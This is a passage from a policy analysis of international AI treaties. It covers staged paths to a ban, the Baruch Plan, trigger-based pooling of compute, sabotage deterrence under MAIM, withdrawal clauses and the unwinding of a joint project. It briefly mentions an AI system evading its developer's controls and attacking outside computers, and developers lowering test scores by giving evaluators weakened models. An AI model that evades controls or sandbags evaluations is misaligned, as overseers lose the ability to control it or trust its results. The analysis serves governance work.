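Signing a framework first and adding duties later may also be too slow. The Montreal Protocol took effect 45 months after governments signed the Vienna Convention. At that pace, an AI framework signed in January 2027 would produce its first binding duties in October 2030, more than two years after the latest date in Lifland and colleagues' November forecasts. Governments would have to write the duties into the framework from the start, to apply only once the trigger is met. This would be harder to sign than an almost empty treaty, but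 a sceptic would need to accept only the expected cost of duties that might never apply.

### From transparency to restriction in stages

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published the proposed superintelligence agreement, also outlines a six-stage path from the present to a ban. The draft presents this path as a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation.

| Stage | What would happen |
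|---|---|
| 1. First transparency | The United States and China promise not to be the first to use AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips |
| 2. Communication | They exchange confidential yearly reports on important systems and announce large training runs in advance |
| 3. Foundations for limits | They negotiate a ban on large training runs and test ways to check how chips are used |
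| 4. Restriction | The ban takes effect, and owners move their chips to monitored sites |
| 5. Preparation | Countries work on alignment, misuse and the concentration of power |
| 6. Development | They build superintelligence with the solutions they have found |

The early stages require little of countries and produce information that the later stages need. A country that has tracked chips for a year will know more about whether a limit can be enforced, and officials who have exchanged yearly reports will have had a chance to check them against their own intelligence. The reports would leave out model weights and algorithms. Stage two also includes shared resources, a small first step toward pooling, so that other countries could benefit from AI without paying for a complete programme of their own.

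By December 2026 the United States and China had parts of the first two stages, including a shared position on human involvement in major military decisions and an unfinished incident channel. Moving from the second stage to the fourth is the hard step. Reports require a government to give up some secrecy, but MIRI's draft would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times that much. The draft would also require any group of more than 16 advanced chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a monitored site.

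The stages have no dates and no conditions for moving from one to the next, so governments could remain at stage two indefinitely. Triggers could supply those conditions. For example, one alarm might trigger stage-two reports and inspections, and a confirmed danger might trigger the move to a joint project instead of a ban.

R Street has the opposite worry, that talks will drift into enforceable limits before anyone has decided to accept them. A government that shares this fear may refuse even the first stage if it knows what the later stages require. MIRI acknowledges in its draft that the agreement would give up the American lead in AI, and the draft permits military attacks on data centres as a last resort. If diplomats described only the first stages, sceptics would have good reason to distrust them. Requiring separate consent for each major restriction would be safer, though it would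 also give every government more chances to stop.

### Benefits for those who join

A treaty can also offer its members something in return for what they give up. Under MIRI's draft, members could gain security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. MacAskill's and Bostrom's designs would let countries own shares.

The ozone treaties show that payment can work. In 1990 rich countries created a fund to help poorer ones replace CFCs. They planned to provide $160 million over three years, or $240 million if China and India joined the protocol, and both countries had joined by mid-1992. The protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with non-members, which gave countries another reason to join.

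Payments of this kind mostly attract countries that are behind. In AI, the leader needs persuading, and the others might have to pay it. In the earlier nine-member example, the loss of its lead raised the United States' cut-off to 40 percent. If the other members gave it compensation worth 2 units, its cut-off would fall to 20 percent, and it would agree at the panel's estimate of 25 percent. The other eight stood to gain 4.5 units between them, so they would still come out ahead. It would be difficult to find compensation that the United States valued as highly as its lead, especially if it saw the lead as a matter of national survival.

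Sheehan objects to an obvious bargain in which China would do more on safety in exchange for looser American chip restrictions. He thinks safety work done as a half-hearted concession to another country will not succeed. He is probably right about safety research, which depends on effort that outsiders can't easily judge. His objection applies less to pooling, because inspectors can count the chips a member has handed over.

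Sharing the wrong benefits could also spread the danger. Canada supplied India with a research reactor for peaceful purposes, and India used plutonium from the reactor in its first nuclear test in 1974. A joint AI project could reduce this risk by sharing profits and online access to its systems while keeping the model weights to itself.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States offered to place its atomic monopoly under an international authority. This plan is the nearest precedent for pooling a dangerous technology. It began with a committee led by the public administrator David Lilienthal, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer was the committee's most influential member.

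The committee thought inspections alone would fail. A plant that makes fuel for reactors can also make material for bombs, so inspectors would have to work out what its owners intended. It therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own or control the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant itself. Countries could keep safer activities, such as research with small reactors, under licence. If inspectors found a dangerous plant that the authority did not run, they would know someone had broken the rules, whatever the plant was for. The authority would also spread its plants among countries, so that no country could gain a decisive advantage by seizing the plants on its own territory.

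Bernard Baruch, a financier chosen by President Truman, presented the American plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He added swift punishment for violators, which no country could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the control system was working. It would also release its atomic secrets in stages.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing bombs within three months, and work out controls afterwards. He also insisted on keeping the veto.

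Each order would have left one side exposed. Baruch's would have required the Soviet Union to open its mines and factories to foreigners while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko's would have required the United States to destroy its bombs without any assurance that the Soviet Union was not building its own. The UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan at the end of December by ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote achieved nothing, because the plan could not work without the Soviet Union. The talks reached an impasse in 1948, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

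The plan may never have had a chance. Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, and his spies had already obtained important details of the American design. The United States tested two more bombs in the Pacific in July 1946, in the middle of the talks, which did little to reassure him. The negotiators all knew what the bomb could do, since it had destroyed two Japanese cities a year earlier. If governments that agreed about the danger could not agree to pool development, evidence of AI's dangers will not be enough by itself.

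Baruch's negotiators also had few of the advantages that could make an early commitment easier. Everyone already knew which country was ahead, and the negotiators asked for a complete system of control without first building trust through smaller agreements. The plan did offer other countries a share of atomic energy, but the Soviet Union expected the United States and its allies to hold a majority in the proposed authority.

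A pooling treaty for AI would raise the same quarrel over who goes first. The United States would probably want inspectors in Chinese data centres before it shared anything valuable, and China would want chips or a real share of control before it admitted them. This would be easier to settle than it was in 1946, because countries can hand over computing power in small parts. If each side transferred a tenth of its chips at a time, and inspectors confirmed each transfer before the next, a country that was cheated would lose only one instalment. However, the United States would put in about five times as much computing power as China at every step.

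Model weights are harder to exchange, because a country that receives a complete copy can keep it even if the deal collapses. The two sides could avoid that problem by leaving their existing models at home and training the project's first model from scratch on the shared chips.

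## What follows the trigger, and how pooling ends

A treaty with a trigger would change how developers and governments behave long before pooling began. Developers that expected joint control might rush to get ahead first, or keep their measured results just below the threshold. A state that expected to lose out might sabotage its rival's AI projects or even bomb them.

### Hurrying to get ahead

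Suppose the treaty limits each developer to 50 percent growth in computing power a year, starting from what it owns when the trigger goes off. A developer that doubles its stock of chips just beforehand will keep twice the computing power of an otherwise equal rival for as long as the limit lasts. Developers that expect the limit therefore have a reason to buy chips faster.

Governments avoided this problem in the Montreal Protocol, adopted in 1987, by basing each country's limit on its CFC use in 1986, so no country could gain by using more at the last minute. An AI treaty could likewise count chips as of a date before the talks began.

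That wouldn't stop a developer from rushing to finish a discovery. A company close to automating AI research would keep whatever it learned, and its government could use the discovery to demand a larger share of the joint project. Setting the shares in the treaty would remove part of that reward.

Some companies might slow down instead. If they expected to lose their data centres without fair payment, they would build fewer of them or build them in countries outside the treaty. Full payment would solve that problem but bring back the rush. Paying only for what each company owned on the earlier date would prevent the rush, but the project would start with fewer chips.

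### Staying just below the threshold

In France, many employment rules apply only to firms with 50 or more employees, and the country has markedly more firms with 49 employees than with 50. AI developers could similarly keep their systems just below a capability threshold. If the systems really are less capable as a result, the threshold has worked. The danger is that developers could lower a system's test results without making it less capable, for example by giving testers a weakened model.

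MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) describes a related tactic, salami slicing, in which a country advances in steps too small for anyone to object to. Eight successive improvements of 10 percent more than double a model's score, but evaluators who compare each model only with the one before it never see a large jump. They should compare every model with the same fixed baseline.

A vague threshold is harder to approach safely. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that American generals have threatened a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying how destructive it would have to be, and that no rival seems willing to test the limit. But vagueness also lets governments explain away evidence they dislike. A treaty could instead publish the threshold, keep the test questions secret, and let evaluators run the tests unannounced.

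### Sabotage and attack

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence alone, because the rival could dominate everyone else if it kept control of the system and would endanger everyone if it lost control. Other states would therefore sabotage the project, starting with cyberattacks and moving up to physical damage and missile strikes if necessary. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which the threat of retaliation deters nuclear war. Under MAIM, states instead threaten to attack before the rival finishes, to prevent it from building superintelligence.

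Hendrycks and his co-authors think states could make the standoff safer by talking about which projects would provoke them, agreeing on inspections, and putting data centres far from cities. Their clearest example of a provocation is a large fleet of AI systems doing AI research without people.

A joint project could itself provoke an attack if it left out a nuclear power. Belfield's design excludes China, and MacAskill's lets it buy in only after the founders have set the terms. If the treaty's public text specified which finding would trigger a merger of the American side's laboratories, Beijing would know roughly how long it had to stop them. Opening membership to both the United States and China from the start would remove much of the motive for an attack.

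#### When an attack would pay

The strength of that motive depends on four quantities. Let p be the chance that the rival will otherwise dominate, L the loss from being dominated, e the share of that loss an attack would prevent, and K the harm the attacker suffers in return. Attacking pays when p is greater than K / (e × L). Some invented figures show how much the answer can vary:

| Attack | K | e | L | Chance of domination above which it pays |
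|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile strikes that are fairly effective | 100 | 0.5 | 500 | 40% |
| Missile strikes that mostly cause delay | 100 | 0.2 | 500 | Never |
| Fairly effective strikes, if nuclear weapons limit the loss | 100 | 0.5 | 200 | Never |
| Covert cyberattacks that mostly cause delay | 10 | 0.2 | 500 | 10% |

Critics of MAIM dispute nearly every quantity in this table. MIRI doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project, because developers can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium plant, probably damaged only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In several war games, the American and Chinese teams sabotaged each other, but both kept building more slowly.

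The loss from falling behind may also be smaller than MAIM assumes. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon argues that even a country with AGI could not be confident of destroying all of a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons, and so could not safely invade it. In the same collection, Karl Mueller of RAND replies in effect that leaders act on what they believe, and some may believe that a rival is about to become invincible. He also notes that China might prefer to let the Americans go first and then copy them, in which case an attack would only hinder that plan.

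Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other without using nuclear weapons. He fears that threatening such strikes would leave both governments close to paranoid as they study ambiguous intelligence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes how American analysts could see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a rush to build superintelligence.

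Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race itself and would exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM. That is a fair reply about the danger of attack, but it doesn't show that preparing to attack would reduce that danger. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only America had superintelligence, a 60 percent chance that it would then do enough damage to delay American AI by six months, and a 60 percent chance that Washington would then back down. Together these imply about a 25 percent chance that MAIM slows AI by at least six months. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, describes the American choice at that point as either racing on under threat of Chinese strikes or negotiating a slower pace for both countries.

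#### Protection instead of threats

Mazarr proposes that the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI industries and make those industries hard to damage. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also recommend resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. Both proposals would lower e in the formula, so attacking would be worthwhile in fewer cases. But Mazarr's methods include hiding and scattering data centres, which would make them harder to inspect as well as harder to bomb. States preparing to pool would do better to protect their sites with guards and cybersecurity.

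A later plan combines MAIM with pooling. An international body would hold most frontier computing power in a few remote sites and monitor how people used it. About 30 percent of the members, acting together, could switch off its chips, and a state with missiles could destroy a site as a last resort. France, Britain and other European countries would announce, in deliberately vague terms, when they might intervene against countries, including allies, that built dangerous AI outside the arrangement.

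These powers would make it harder for anyone to use the body to dominate the world, but they would also make the body fragile. If it had nine members, any three could stop the work, perhaps because of a false alarm or to extract a favour. A French threat to bomb American data centres would be as hard to believe as a Chinese one, and might do more to break up an alliance than to create a joint project. The plan's proponent is unsure whether it would do more good than harm.

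### One jump or several levels

If a single finding moved the world straight from competition to a joint project, developers would have the most reason to rush, cheat or attack just before that finding. Governments would need strong evidence to accept such a large change, and would then have to start merging from scratch.

Smaller steps can rest on weaker evidence because a false alarm does less harm. They also save time later, because inspectors can count a country's chips and lawyers can settle who owns what before a merger becomes urgent.

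Levels have their own drawbacks. Developers may respond to the mildest level by speeding up their work before the strictest one takes effect. Governments may take an easy step, announce that they have dealt with the problem, and go no further.

### An illustration with three levels

The following design is an illustration, and no government or organisation has proposed it. It assumes a treaty that includes the United States and China, and a standing panel of experts.

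| Element | Level 1: shared monitoring | Level 2: a cap on growth | Level 3: a joint project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Serious incidents | Speed of progress at each frontier developer | How close the race is, and how developers behave in it |
| Threshold | An AI system evades its developer's controls and attacks outside computers | Twice the speed of a fixed earlier period, with AI as the main cause | Developers in two countries are within a year of automating AI research, and at least one is breaking the cap or cutting safety work because of the other |
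| Standard of proof | One independent investigation with access to the developer's records | More likely than not, on two independent measurements | At least 75 percent probability, after a second team has checked the evidence |
| Decision-maker | The panel, by simple majority | The panel, but the cap lapses after 90 days unless Washington and Beijing both confirm it | Washington and Beijing together, after a finding by the panel |
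| Consequence | Members exchange chip counts, place evaluators in companies and prepare for a merger | Computing power for training and research grows by at most 25 percent a year from a backdated baseline, and joint teams inspect it | Members hand over chips a tenth at a time, train a new model together and end frontier training elsewhere |
| Exit | Ends after a year unless the panel renews it | Ends after six months unless both governments renew it | Ends after five years unless members extend it, with earlier loosening if they meet agreed safety conditions |

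The standard of proof rises with the harm a false alarm would do. Level 3 also requires evidence about competition, without which a pause might be the better answer.

The 90-day rule at Level 2 is a compromise between speed and consent. Neither government could block the cap at the start, when delay would do the most harm, but neither would be bound by it for long against its will.

#### The public record of 2026

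Level 1 would have begun in August 2026, when METR confirmed the main facts of the Hugging Face attack. Sceptics could argue that agents in a hacking test were doing roughly what the testers wanted, but against the wrong target. They could also ask whether METR had seen enough of OpenAI's records in its brief investigation. The first objection wouldn't matter because this threshold doesn't depend on motive, and the panel could answer the second by asking for more records.

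Parts of Level 1 happened anyway. Anthropic let evaluators in, and the United States and China agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. But the two countries did not exchange chip counts or prepare for a merger.

Level 2 would probably not have begun by December, but it would have been close. METR's estimate for Anthropic was 1.9, with a wide margin of error, so the chance that the true figure exceeds 2 is not far from even. The treaty would also require a second, comparable measurement, and nobody has published one. A judge who agreed with Cotra that Anthropic had passed its own threshold of 2 might vote to start the cap. Another might point to METR's lower figure for all developers, or to Tadepalli's doubt that AI was the main cause.

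Level 3 was further away. Some judges might accept that developers in both countries were within a year of automating AI research, because the earliest November forecasts pointed to February 2027 and the best Chinese models were only months behind. Others would rely on the later forecasts and disagree. But there was no cap to break, and no public evidence that an American or Chinese developer had cut safety work because of a rival in the other country.

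Thresholds written after the events prove little, because the writer can choose them to fit what happened. If the speed threshold had been 1.5, METR's estimate would have passed it, and only the lack of a second measurement would have prevented the cap.

Levels can also waste time. Suppose a second team confirms in January 2027 that progress has doubled, governments take six months to see whether the cap works, and preparation at Level 1 has cut the time needed for a merger from 18 months to nine. The joint project would then be ready in April 2028, only three months earlier than if governments had begun an unprepared merger in January 2027. Without the six-month trial, it would be ready in October 2027. A treaty with levels should therefore let governments move straight to the highest level when its threshold is met.

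### Deciding when limits can end

Agreements of this kind also need a way to end, both when the danger has passed and when the arrangement has failed. Lennart Finke examines this problem in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (July 2026), assuming a treaty between the NATO countries and China that caps the computing power developers may use to train a model. States could relax the treaty by raising the cap in steps.

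Finke looked at eight treaties or pairs of treaties, covering nuclear and biological weapons, missile defence, warships, climate and ozone. None lists specific conditions that would show its purpose was complete and end the treaty outright. Most of their exit rules cover countries that want to leave early.

A good condition for relaxing limits would, in Finke's view, have four properties. It would be accurate, which means that it tracked the real level of risk even when companies tried to satisfy it cheaply. Members could verify it without argument. It would preserve their sovereignty by leaving them a plausible way out if they changed their minds. And it would have worked in an earlier treaty. He puts accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, and rates seven options:

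| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress on safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
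| Conditions written later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Progress on safety is the only option with high accuracy, but nobody can yet say how much progress is enough. In one of Finke's examples, testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system give harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did within five days. If treaty members had accepted the closed test as proof of safety, they would have relaxed the treaty's limits too soon.

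Finke therefore recommends a fixed five-year period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society, and members would have to approve them. If members couldn't agree by the end of that period, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end.

This is a sensible use of the time a treaty provides, but the fixed end date could bring back the rush that a trigger causes. Developers that expected the limits to end would stockpile chips and plan large training runs for the day after they ended. Members could reduce the incentive to do this by raising the cap gradually after the five years.

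### Leaving early

#### Four months' notice

Finke would also let a member leave in extraordinary circumstances, on four months' notice. He imagines a country outside the treaty that was far behind but has now bought enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and has started to build a data centre. The members would then need to be free of the limit in time to stay ahead. Developers planned to take at least 12 months to build the largest new data centres, but the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months.

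The calculation leaves little margin. If the outsider takes four months to build and members notice after one, a four-month notice period would keep them from responding until a month after the outsider finishes. Monitoring chip sales could give them earlier warning. Finke notes that four months would be fairly short for a treaty, since about 28 percent of 86 agreements in an earlier study had notice periods of four months or less. If no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, he would leave out the right to withdraw.

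#### North Korea and the "extraordinary events" clause

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has the best-known clause of this kind. A member may leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the subject of the treaty have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must explain those events to the other members and the UN Security Council and give three months' notice (Finke gives six, but Article X sets three). Each country judges this for itself, so nobody else has to agree that the events were extraordinary.

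North Korea gave notice in March 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the notice a day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving, citing American hostility and a resolution by the IAEA, and claimed that it needed to wait only one more day. Many members do not recognise the withdrawal, and the United States considers North Korea in violation of the treaty. The dispute did not stop North Korea from testing a nuclear bomb in 2006.

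A great power can use such a clause even more easily. In 2002 the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty under a similarly worded clause, arguing that the treaty prevented it from defending itself against terrorists and hostile states. An AI treaty could name the events that justify leaving, such as an outsider's new data centre, and have the expert panel confirm the facts. That would expose a weak excuse but would not stop a country determined to leave.

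### Taking a merged project apart

A country that leaves a treaty on limits still has its own laboratories and can start a larger training run the next day. A country that leaves a joint project after handing everything over to it may have nothing to restart. Finke's reasoning about notice would give a different answer in that case, because four months might be enough to build a data centre but not to fill it with chips, assemble a research team and train a competitive model. A member that feared being stranded might secretly keep some of its chips and staff at home, which would undermine the project from the beginning.

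The European Coal and Steel Community offers limited guidance on how to end pooling. Its 50-year treaty expired on schedule in July 2002. By then the European Community could take over its work and remaining funds. The mines and steelworks had belonged to their own companies throughout, so there was little to divide.

Chips would in principle be the easiest part of an AI project to divide, because members could take back computing power in proportion to what they had put in. But if most of the data centres stayed in the United States, an American government that wanted to leave could keep them. Other members might be able to lock the chips remotely, as in MacAskill's design, but could not retrieve them. Those members would be safer if the project put some of its data centres in other countries from the start.

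When the project ended, staff would go home knowing how the other members build AI. A country that had been two years behind when it joined might leave with people who could build a frontier system. Ending the project could therefore restart the race with more competitors than before. Limiting the most sensitive methods to small teams would reduce this risk, but it would also slow the work and make members suspicious of one another.

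Weights pose the hardest problem because members can copy them. *Who's Driving?* (Young, 2025) describes a hypothetical consortium whose leading members share weights as they train them. A member would automatically lose access within 72 hours if inspectors confirmed that it had committed a violation. It would get no future models, but it could keep every model it had already copied. A joint project therefore has another reason to keep its weights locked and offer members only online access.

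A departing member might demand a copy of the latest model as its share of the investment. Giving one to every member that left would spread the technology that pooling was meant to contain. The treaty could instead promise money and continued online access, at a price fixed before anyone knew which member would leave. Once a member gave notice, it would lose access to new research so that it could not collect secrets before leaving. It would keep its vote on safety until it left, so that it still had some protection against the others.

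The end of the five-year term would need similar care. If members can't agree to extend a joint project, someone still has the weights, whereas a treaty on limits would lapse and each country would go back to its own work. The treaty should require the weights to stay locked until members decide what to do with them, even if every other part of the project has ended. Members would need to pay for the guards and secure computers in advance, since a government that wanted the weights could otherwise stop contributing and wait for the security to lapse.
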